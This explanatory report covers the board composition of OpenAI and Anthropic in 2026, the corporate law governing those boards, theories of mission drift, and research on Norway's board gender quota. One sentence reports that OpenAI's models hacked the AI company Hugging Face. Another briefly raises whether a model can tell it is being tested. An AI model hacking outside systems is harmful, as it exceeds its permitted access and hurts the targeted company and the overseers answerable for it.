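# Who sits on the boards of leading AI companies, and whether those boards constrain commercial development

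## What a board can do, and what would count as constraining a company

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each has a board of directors, either its own or its parent company's, with legal authority over the business and its managers. Shareholders choose most boards, but OpenAI and Anthropic have different arrangements because their founders doubted that the profit motive would keep a dangerous technology safe. A nonprofit appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company, and a trust whose members have no financial stake picks most of Anthropic's. Whether either arrangement can constrain the company depends first on fairly ordinary company law.

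### What directors decide, and who picks them

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets out what their boards can do. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board either manages the corporation or directs the people who do. In any large company it does the latter, and executives run the business day to day. *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide, explains that the board hires and fires the executives and oversees long-term strategy. Some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes start-ups, where venture capital investors insist on board seats and the board approves pay, stock options and the budget and advises on choices such as selling the company.

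A board has authority over the whole business, so it could decide whether to release an AI model. But standard lists of board decisions don't include model releases, and executives will normally decide unless the company's own rules refer the question to the board.

Stockholders elect directors, usually at an annual meeting. Each share carries one vote unless the charter (the company's founding document) provides otherwise. Under the default rule in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, the candidates with the most votes fill the seats (plurality voting), so an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote. Nearly 66% of the US companies in the S&P 1500 index require some form of majority instead, according to The Corporate Governance Advisor (2026). Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove a director, in most cases without giving a reason.

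The charter can divide the stock into share classes with different voting and economic rights, so a shareholder can hold most of the votes without owning most of the company. One class might carry ten votes a share and another none. The charter can also give a class the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause.

Suppose a company has 1,000 votes. A founder holds one special share with 501 votes and no claim on profits. Outside investors hold 499 ordinary shares, which carry one vote each and a claim to all the profits. When five board seats come up for election, the founder's five candidates get 501 votes each and the investors' five get 499, so the founder fills every seat with 50.1% of the votes. If the investors later try to remove a director, they fall short by the same margin. If some investors don't vote, the founder's share of the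 votes cast grows.

Two charter provisions would change the result. The first is cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes on a few candidates. The investors' 2,495 votes (499 for each of five seats) would then secure two of the five seats. The second is a separate class election, which Anthropic has. Its founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through what *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as a single special share. But the trust elects four of the seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), so the founders' majority decides only the other three seats.

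Stock exchanges have separate rules for majority-controlled companies. A Nasdaq rule published by the US markets regulator, the SEC (2009), defines a controlled company as one in which an individual, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the votes for directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors, meaning directors who are not executives and have no disqualifying ties to the company under the rules. Nor does it need an independent committee to set executives' pay, according to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*. Other investors in a controlled company therefore have fewer votes than the controller and may also have fewer independent directors on the board.

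### What the law requires of directors

Directors owe the organisation they serve a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Care means informing themselves and critically reading what management gives them, though Delaware courts find a breach only when directors are grossly negligent. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders rather than for personal gain, and it rules out breaking the law to make money.

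Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if a majority of the directors have no conflict of interest and they act with care and in good faith. In practice, directors do not have to pursue every dollar of profit. A board that delays a product because it might be dangerous faces little legal risk, provided it can connect the delay to the company's long-term interests. Releasing the product carries just as little risk, so the law does not push directors very hard in either direction.

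A stated mission changes what directors are supposed to weigh. It changes much less about who can take them to court.

| Form | Who chooses the directors | What they must serve | Who can sue over a neglected mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Stockholders | The corporation and its stockholders | Stockholders can sue for breach of duty, but there is no separate mission to enforce |
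| Public benefit corporation | Stockholders | A balance of stockholders' money, the people affected and a stated public benefit | Stockholders with at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less |
| Nonprofit that controls a company | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's charitable purpose, at the level of the nonprofit | The nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general |
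| Trust that elects directors | Trustees, through a special share class | The trust's declared purpose, for the trustees; the company's usual duties, for the directors | Whoever the terms of the trust empower to sue the trustees |

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must strike the balance in the table. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter makes that duty easy to satisfy. A decision must be informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to serve, so someone harmed by a PBC's product cannot sue over the balance. More stockholders can sue once the company goes public. In a private PBC worth $100 billion, a stockholder would need $2 billion of stock to bring the case, while after a listing $2 million is enough. But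 only stockholders can sue, and they seldom object when a company favors profit.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that usually only a nonprofit's directors and the attorney general have standing to sue, and that Delaware does not give donors standing. Enforcement then rests with the attorney general, who has other duties but also real leverage, as the OpenAI nonprofit's control of the company since 2025 demonstrates.

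An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees misbehave, but a trust like Anthropic's exists for a purpose and has no beneficiaries, so its terms have to name someone who can enforce them. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company can sue, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* rightly describes this arrangement as curious, because shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money but would be very unlikely to sue trustees who allowed something risky and profitable.

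An AI company's mission is supposed to protect the general public, but the public cannot enforce that mission in court under any of the four forms. Whether the company upholds its mission therefore depends almost entirely on its directors.

### Five conditions for a constraint

A board constrains a company when the company does something its management would not have done without the board. Five things have to be true for that to happen.

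1. The board has legal power over the decision. A developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do on finding them, may leave releases to the chief executive, as OpenAI's does. A board can always threaten to replace the chief executive, but that is a blunt way to delay one model.
2. The directors are willing to use the power. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for people who sit on the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and its commercial company, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".
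3. They learn of the problem in time. Directors get most of their information from the executives they oversee, and Delaware law protects a director who relies on officers' reports in good faith. Not knowing is legally quite comfortable.
4. The decision survives the response of staff, investors and suppliers. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman was back within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.
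5. The outcome differs from what management would have chosen anyway.

The last condition is the hardest to check because it depends on something that did not happen. Suppose a developer announces that it has postponed a model by six weeks for safety testing, with its board's full support. The directors may have refused management's request to launch, or approved a delay that management wanted. Or management may have wanted to launch but never asked, because it guessed that the directors would object. The press release would be the same in all three cases. In the third, the board would have constrained the company, but the minutes would show no vote. Outsiders rarely see the minutes anyway. As Aprill put it, companies are "not required to make very much public".

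Open conflict is easier to see than private restraint, but it gives a skewed sample. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes what happened after Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Unilever agreed to a board controlled by independent directors, who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. Then in July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight, and in 2022 it gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely. An outsider in 2020 could not have known whether the directors had been restraining Unilever for twenty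 years or doing nothing, and the dispute that did become public was one the directors lost.

The best evidence is therefore a record of what management wanted beforehand, such as an email, sworn testimony, or a launch date that slipped after a board meeting. Without such a record, a company's own account of its board's influence deserves some suspicion, because the company benefits from a reputation for restraint. But the absence of visible clashes does not prove that a board is idle.

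Even a board that met all five conditions might not make AI development safer overall. If one developer's board holds a product back and a competitor sells something similar the next month, the board has constrained its company but hasn't kept that kind of product off the market. Fried and Reiter argue that this will happen unless such guardians spread throughout the industry, because companies without them will rush to take the opportunities that companies with them give up. Testing that argument requires evidence about how companies compete, as well as how a single board behaves.

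### Why a mission might erode

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales proposed the best-known theory of how companies lose their social commitments in a 2017 article, calling the process "amoral drift." It can happen even if shareholders aren't greedy. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts the argument, a bidder offers to pay a premium for a company that is behaving well at some cost to profit, and plans to raise profits by behaving badly. Each shareholder weighs the premium against the social harm, but feels responsible for the harm only to the extent that their own shares might decide the outcome.

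Put roughly, a shareholder sells when

premium > (chance of being decisive) × (how much they mind the harm).

Suppose the premium is worth $1,000 to a shareholder who would give up $20,000 to prevent the harm. As sole owner, that person would refuse the bid. With a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, the person counts the harm as only $2 and sells. Everyone else reasons the same way, so the bidder wins even if every shareholder would have preferred the bid to fail. Directors who foresee this and want to keep their seats drop the costly good behaviour before any bidder appears. Many directors also believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, which produces the same drift without a bidder.

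Hart and Zingales suggested three remedies: commitments in the charter, shares with unequal votes, and entrenched boards like those of charitable foundations. All three take power from ordinary shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic have built versions of them. They should work against a hostile takeover, because buying ordinary shares would not give a bidder control.

Shareholders are only one source of pressure on a company. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, was the first to apply amoral drift to AI companies, in an article written just after Altman's return. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) summarises the argument that a company serious about its social purpose has to limit the power of both investors and executives, and that even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. AI's high costs make this worse, because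 a developer that must repeatedly raise billions of dollars has to keep investors happy whether or not they can vote.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes this further with the idea of "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in a company's future profits. Researchers paid in equity can resign together, and a cloud provider that is also an investor can offer them jobs. Neither needs votes to do this, so a charter that limits shareholders' power does not limit theirs. Of the five conditions, the special structures mostly supply legal power and help with willingness, while drift makes it harder for a decision to survive. This seems to be the strongest part of the pessimistic case, although it assumes that staff will care more about their equity than about the mission, which may not be true at every company or at all times.

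In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic's legal advisers made a case for expecting a governance structure to hold. The PBC form permits directors to pursue the mission alongside investors' returns, and the trust's special class of shares is meant to commit them to doing so. Directors chosen by people with no financial stake do not have to please investors to keep their seats. Research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe than in the United States, gives this case some support. These companies have been fairly profitable, and scholars credit this form of ownership with helping to preserve a founding mission.

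Fried and Reiter worry instead that such guardians may do too much. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.) A public mission is too open-ended for anyone to tie directors' pay to it, and people who answer to nobody can misjudge badly. At Ben & Jerry's, and in their view at OpenAI in 2023, the directors hurt investors and also set back their own cause. These are only two cases, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, and a poor basis for predicting a third. But they identify a real trade-off, because nobody can easily undo a disastrous decision by guardians whom investors cannot remove, while guardians whom investors can remove have a reason to avoid any decision that would provoke them. Anthropic chose the second risk by letting a large enough majority of its stockholders end the trust's power.

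## Who sits on the boards in late 2026

Directors have to be willing to use their power and able to recognise a problem when they hear about one, and both depend a good deal on who they are. OpenAI and Anthropic have four governing bodies. OpenAI has one board for its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and another for its commercial company, OpenAI Group. Anthropic has a board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of that board. In autumn 2026, people from business and finance held most of the outside seats on all three boards, and the only two AI safety researchers sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board.

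### The rosters

| Body and date | Seats filled | Executives or founders | Women | AI researchers | AI safety researchers | Finance and business | Government and national security | Country of career |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2026 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | US 10, Brazil 1 |
| OpenAI Group, October 2026 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | US 8, Brazil 1 |
| Anthropic's board, 7 October 2026 | 6 of 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | US 5, Switzerland 1 |
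| Trustees of Anthropic's trust, 21 October 2026 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | US 4 |
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | unchecked | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Chinese and European developers | unchecked | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The unchecked rows have no counts, and the patterns at OpenAI and Anthropic may not hold at those companies.

Each person is counted in every column that applies. "Executives or founders" means people who work for the company or founded it. AI researchers have done machine learning research, and AI safety researchers have made safety a main subject of theirs. "Finance and business" covers outside directors who have spent most of their careers running, advising or investing in companies. "Government and national security" covers people who have held a senior government or military post or had a career in security policy, but a seat on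 an advisory panel is not enough. Country means where the person's main employer is based. There is no column for race or ethnicity because OpenAI and Anthropic do not state it for their directors, and names and photographs are a poor guide.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight directors of the OpenAI Foundation: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and seven others whom the company calls independent. Three more joined between July and September.

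| Director | Background | Counts under |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce; runs the AI start-up Sierra | Finance and business |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Executives or founders |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora | Finance and business |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician and nonprofit leader | Women |
| Zico Kolter | Professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | AI researchers; AI safety researchers |
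| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general; former head of the National Security Agency | Government and national security |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Finance and business |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Finance and business; women |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of Nubank, a digital bank | Finance and business |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY, a US bank | Finance and business |
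| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher; adviser at a US government AI centre | AI researchers; AI safety researchers; government and national security |

Desmond-Hellmann is the hardest to classify. She was on the board of the drug company Pfizer when she joined OpenAI's, so under a looser rule she would be included in the business count, raising it from six to seven.

Nine of the eleven, all but Kolter and Christiano, also sit on OpenAI Group's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under its new structure. The board that oversees OpenAI's commercial business therefore has no AI researcher with a vote, although Taylor and D'Angelo have long experience running software companies. Christiano attends as a non-voting observer, as the OpenAI Foundation announced in September. He can hear what management tells the directors and raise objections,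 which may help with learning about dangers in time.

At Anthropic, the co-founders Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, hold two seats. Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital holds a third. The trust chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* listed the same six directors in June. Every outside director comes from business or finance. Dario Amodei is the only AI researcher, and a looser rule would also count him as a safety researcher because he has published on AI safety.

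The trust's fourth seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, had resigned from it in May, and loops presumes that the reason was a conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading, describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members", a count that includes empty seats. With one seat vacant, the trust's choices made up half of the directors who could vote, and under the charter in force in October the chief executive could break a tie. The trust therefore gave up its voting majority for at least four months by leaving the seat unfilled.

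The same filing names Daniela Amodei as chair of the board. A chair usually has a large say in what directors discuss. Anthropic's chair is also a senior manager, while OpenAI's comes from outside the company.

The trust had four trustees after Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, was appointed in October. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the others as Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The fifth place had been open since August.

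### Women on AI company boards

The best figures for the wider industry come from a study of 140 of the best-funded private AI companies headquartered in California, described in *More than 40% of AI startups in California have zero women* (Hinchliffe, 2025). The office of Jennifer Siebel Newsom, the governor's wife, produced the study with the data company Crunchbase and Illumyn Impact, a group formerly called Him for Her. California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but the study leaves out public companies such as Alphabet and Meta.

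Women held 15% of the board seats, and more than 40% of the boards had no women. The share of seats held by women was higher at companies with more funding. At companies with $50 million to $99 million in funding, women held 9% of seats and 62% of boards were all male. Above $100 million, women held 19% of seats and 32% of boards were all male.

Hinchliffe suggests that AI companies may add women when they start to need people with commercial and operational experience. Founders and investors hold most of the seats on private boards, and women are scarce in both groups. Boards also tend to recruit from their members' own networks. This plausibly explains why young companies have so few women directors. But the study compares different companies at one moment, so the gap between the funding bands doesn't show that any company's board changes as it grows.

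The share of women on the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic has fallen. In March 2024, OpenAI added Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Fidji Simo, then the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, which made three women on a board of seven (43%). By autumn 2026, the Foundation's board had two women among eleven directors (18%). Simo had taken an executive job at OpenAI, and the three newest directors are all men. Anthropic's board had two women among four directors in 2023 and the same two among six in October 2026. Every director the trust has chosen is a man, as is everyone who has joined the trust since it began.

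The two developers still look fairly ordinary compared with California's better-funded companies. Women hold 18% of the seats on the Foundation's board, 22% on OpenAI Group's and 33% on Anthropic's. But these boards are so small that replacing one man with a woman would raise each figure by at least nine percentage points. The figures can't show whether a board with more women would restrain its company more.

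### How the mix of expertise has changed

In 2021, when OpenAI was much smaller, its nonprofit board recruited Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI (2021) cited her expertise in AI policy and global AI strategy. She left after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and the small board that took over was all male for a time. In 2024 the company rebuilt the board, mainly with people who had run large organisations.

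Technical safety expertise returned to the board. When Kolter joined in August 2024, OpenAI (2024) said his appointment would add knowledge of AI safety and alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). Kolter studies how reliably machine learning models behave and how to test them automatically. Christiano, who joined two years later, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and later evaluated frontier models for the US government.

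In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation also announced the appointments of two finance executives, Vélez and Vince, to both boards. Vélez was a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia before founding Nubank, which now has more than 135 million customers. Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, including as chief risk officer and treasurer. OpenAI was considering a stock market listing as early as 2027, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took the appointments as the clearest sign yet that it was preparing for one. That seems right, since public investors want directors who understand accounts and securities rules.

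OpenAI's nonprofit board had no safety researchers at the start of 2024 and now has some. OpenAI has put them only on that board, while the bankers have votes on both boards.

Anthropic's board began with a closer link to people who worried about AI risk. In 2023 its one director besides the Amodeis and Razavi was Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that has paid for much of the research on AI safety. He left in 2024. The trust has since placed Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan on the board, all of them corporate executives. (Anthropic's announcement did not credit Liddell's appointment to the trust, but loops works it out by elimination.)

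The trustees who made these choices have no shares to protect, yet they have never picked a safety researcher. The simplest account of commercial pressure, in which investors push out people who care about the mission, does not easily explain this. Perhaps the trustees believe that the company already employs plenty of safety researchers and needs directors who can supervise a very large business. Anthropic also partly shapes the conditions under which they choose, since its managers know the candidates and work with whoever gets the seat.

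The trust's own membership has changed even more. Its first five trustees were:

- Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center
- Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with a long history in defence
- Kanika Bahl, the head of Evidence Action, a charity that runs health programmes in poor countries
- Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI
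- Neil Buddy Shah

Of the original trustees, only Shah remains. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique of the arrangement, reports that the first two to leave were Matheny, who wanted to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano, who joined the US AI Safety Institute. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. The successors, in order of appointment, are Fontaine, whose background is in security; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court; Bernanke, an economist who joined in July; and Stubbs, a physicist who joined in October.

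The change in expertise wasn't complete, because Matheny already had a security background and Shah still runs a health charity. The largest loss is in AI safety. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* listed it first among the kinds of expertise the trustees were to have, and the company's November 2026 filing still lists it. But after Christiano left in 2024, none of the trustees was an AI safety researcher. He is now on the nonprofit board of Anthropic's main rival.

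### What critics say the boards lack

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and both halves of that seem fair. Bernanke ran the US central bank through the 2008 financial crisis, and Stubbs has led large scientific projects and was Harvard's dean of science. They are used to weighing evidence under pressure and have little reason to fear an AI company. Bernanke has also endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, so he at least takes the danger seriously.

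But someone can take a danger seriously without being able to check a technical claim about it. Suppose Anthropic's managers report that a new model passed its safety tests. A specialist would ask whether the model could tell it was being tested, or whether the tests covered the behaviour that matters most. Someone without that background can hire advisers to ask these questions, but first has to suspect that they need asking. Trustees can perhaps manage without this knowledge, because their main power is to choose directors. Its absence is harder to excuse on a board that may have to decide about a particular model, and neither company's commercial board has an outside director with a specialist's background.

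Some people doubt that adding safety researchers solves the problem. Another safety researcher, replying to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, objected that ties to OpenAI had led people in the field, including both of them, "to behave in low-integrity ways". The worry is that an expert who joins a company's board will stop criticising it in public and will lend it credibility. The OpenAI Foundation instead calls Christiano an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. The timing gives the sceptics some support. A deal with California's attorney general required OpenAI to add another nonprofit-only director by late October 2026, and it did so about six weeks before the deadline. The announcement also came less than two months after news broke that OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI Report Card* calls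 the appointment closer to a public relations move than to proactive governance. But a company that wanted only good publicity could have chosen someone much less likely to cause trouble.

The directors are also short of time. OpenAI's nonprofit board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, questioned how much a handful of part-time directors could do in that role. Kolter, who chairs the committee, also has a university career. Christiano keeps his post at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has to stay out of anything involving OpenAI and out of all model evaluations. These restrictions address one conflict of interest but keep an expert evaluator away from the government's own tests.

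The other directors are busy too. Taylor, Vélez and Vince each run a company, and Vince also serves on the boards of a hospital and an arts centre. The Foundation's directors also oversee a charity. Inside Philanthropy values it at $130 billion and found in mid-2026 that it still had no executive director, months after starting to look for one. Directors with so little time depend even more on management's summaries.

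Some OpenAI directors also have business ties to the company. Taylor's company, Sierra, is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners", according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed that D'Angelo, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally owned shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after OpenAI's restructuring. Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion, including about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that OpenAI has been negotiating to buy electricity from.

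OpenAI calls both Taylor and D'Angelo independent directors. A director can meet the formal definition of independence and still have a conflict of interest. One who owns shares in a chip supplier gains when OpenAI buys more chips, so slowing down training would hurt that interest. D'Angelo voted to remove Altman in 2023, so a financial tie does not always make a director obedient. But when a board later approves an expansion, outsiders cannot know how much the tie mattered.

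Anthropic's trustees have fewer financial ties. They own no shares, receive none of the profits and are paid only for their time, as Anthropic explained when Bernanke joined. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

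Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to be Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, but his move shows a gap in the rules on money. A ban on owning Anthropic shares doesn't remove trustees' financial incentive to stay on good terms with the company they are supposed to check if they can move straight into well-paid jobs there. A waiting period of a few years before taking such jobs would reduce that incentive.

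Nobody sits on Anthropic's or OpenAI's board to represent the people most affected by AI, although the directors' legal duty to weigh those people's interests could cover, for example, workers who lose their jobs to automation. Nearly all the directors have built their careers in the United States. Vélez and Shah know poorer countries well, but from running a bank and a charity. Anthropic says the trust's mix of backgrounds reflects AI's likely effects on global health, international security and society. Deciding who should speak for everyone an AI company affects would be hard, but workers or users could elect a director without settling that question.

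### The case for directors who have run things

The companies mainly respond that businesses of this size need directors who have managed something comparable. When Liddell joined Anthropic's board, the company pointed to his more than 30 years in senior jobs at large organisations, including time as deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. Taylor similarly defended the two bankers' appointments to OpenAI's boards, saying their experience would be invaluable as the company served more people and businesses.

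This argument is stronger than critics tend to allow. Most of a board's work has little to do with AI alignment theory. Directors have to notice when a chief executive's figures don't add up, when a project is out of control or when managers have stopped passing on bad news, and people who have run large organisations have seen all of these. Vince's years as a chief risk officer are relevant because that job involves telling profitable parts of a bank to take fewer risks. As Anthropic noted, Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Drug companies cannot sell a medicine until regulators accept the evidence that it is safe and effective, so a director with that experience may well consider a delay for more testing normal.

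Still, the directors gained that experience under outside enforcement. A drug company waits because a regulator can refuse approval, and a bank's risk officer can cite supervisors and capital rules. At an AI developer, directors might have to insist on a delay that no regulator has demanded while a competitor goes ahead. The careers of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business directors don't clearly show how they would act in that situation. Their experience of running companies also doesn't justify leaving the safety specialists off the commercial boards. Anthropic's board has an empty seat, which the trust could give to a safety specialist.

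## Evidence from outside AI: Norway's board quota and Denmark's foundation-owned companies

The unusual structures at OpenAI and Anthropic depend on two unproven ideas, that changing the directors will change a board's decisions and that people with no stake in the profits will protect a mission. The AI industry has had too few of these boards, for too short a time, to test either idea properly. Norway and Denmark provide more evidence, because Norway made hundreds of companies change their directors within a few years and Danish foundations have controlled large businesses for generations.

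### How Norway's quota worked

Comparing companies with and without women directors is a poor way to measure the women's effect, because companies choose their directors and their circumstances affect the choice. *A Female Style in Corporate Leadership?* (Matsa and Miller, 2012) cites evidence that companies are more likely to promote women after a period of bad results. That alone could make women leaders look harmful even if they made no difference.

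Norway's quota law took away much of companies' choice over how many women and men sat on their boards. It covered public limited companies, the legal form of listed Norwegian companies, but not private limited companies. On boards of ten or more, women and men each had to hold at least 40% of the seats that shareholders fill. Smaller boards had fixed minimums, such as two women on a board of five, the average size. Women's share of shareholder-filled seats rose from about 5% in 2001 to roughly 40% by early 2008, according to *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited* (Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn, 2022).

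Economists call the quota a natural experiment because it changed some companies much more than others, for reasons unrelated to their performance. Politicians wanted equality between the sexes, not a particular business outcome. Companies with all-male boards had to replace the most directors. Researchers can also compare the affected companies with exempt private companies and with companies in neighbouring countries.

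The news of the law came out in stages, and the argument over its costs turns partly on the dates.

| Date | News |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2002 | The trade minister unexpectedly backs a quota in a tabloid interview |
| 23 February 2002 | The minister withdraws the support |
| 8 March 2002 | Newspapers report that the government will propose a quota after all |
| 16 June 2003 | Investors learn that the bill has gone to Parliament; it passes that December, with a clause cancelling the quota if companies comply voluntarily by 2005 |
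| 1 December 2005 | The prime minister says the quota will become mandatory, probably with fines |
| 9 December 2005 | The Cabinet makes it mandatory, and the penalty is forced liquidation |

Companies had two years to comply, and all had done so by April 2008. *Director informativeness following board gender balancing* (Eckbo and Ødegaard, 2025) notes that Norway is now extending the quota to private companies with at least 30 employees or sales above 50 million kroner (about $5 million).

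### Whether the quota cost shareholders money

The best-known study, Ahern and Dittmar's *The Changing of the Boards* (2012), found that the quota cost companies a lot. It began with an event study, which measures how share prices move when news breaks. It compared the return of each of 94 Oslo-listed companies over the five trading days centred on 22 February 2002 with the average return of US companies in the same industry. The Norwegian companies did 2.57% worse on average, and those with all-male boards did 3.52 percentage points worse than those with at least one woman.

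They then checked for lasting damage to Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. Companies chose how quickly to comply, so comparing early and late compliers would have brought back the original problem. Ahern and Dittmar used the share of women on each board in 2002 to predict how much the law would force it to change, then tested whether companies facing a bigger change lost more value by 2009. They put the loss at 20% or more for companies with all-male boards.

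Eckbo and colleagues re-examined both results and found no reliable effect. Their simplest objection is that the five-day window also included the market's response to the minister's change of mind. The interview appeared on a Friday and the retraction on Saturday, so investors could not react to the retraction until Monday. When Eckbo and colleagues separated the days, they found no significant movement on Friday. The fall, of 1.99%, came on Monday, mostly among companies with all-male boards. Taken at face value, this would mean that investors valued these companies less once a quota became less likely.

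But Monday's fall doesn't mean much either, because shares on the same exchange tend to rise and fall together. Ahern and Dittmar had treated their 94 companies as 94 separate pieces of evidence. If the average correlation between two companies' returns is ρ and there are N companies, the true margin of error is larger than the assumed one by a factor of

√(1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

With 94 companies and a correlation of 0.10, which is typical for Oslo, the factor is about 3.2, so a result that seemed to be three standard errors from zero would be less than one standard error away. After this correction, neither the five-day fall nor Monday's was statistically significant.

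Eckbo and colleagues also tested the later announcements. The only significant share-price movement was a rise on 8 March 2002. Parliament approved a large gas field in the Barents Sea that same day, and shares in foreign oil companies listed in Oslo, which the quota did not cover, rose by a similar amount. Over the six years to April 2008, shares in companies that had started with all-male boards did no better or worse than standard models of returns predict.

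The dispute over Tobin's Q is about company size. Ahern and Dittmar's method works only if the number of women on a board in 2002 affected a company's later value solely through the quota. But larger companies had more women on their boards in 2002 and also came through the financial crisis better. Eckbo and colleagues replaced the share of women in the calculation with 2002 sales and got a similar result. When they excluded five large government-controlled companies, which had better access to money during the crisis, the effect of the quota was no longer significant.

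Eckbo and colleagues make the stronger argument, since a result that depends on five companies is hard to rely on. But they have not shown that the quota didn't reduce companies' value. Their corrected estimate for the first five days was still a fall of 2.2%, though the data were too noisy to distinguish it from no change.

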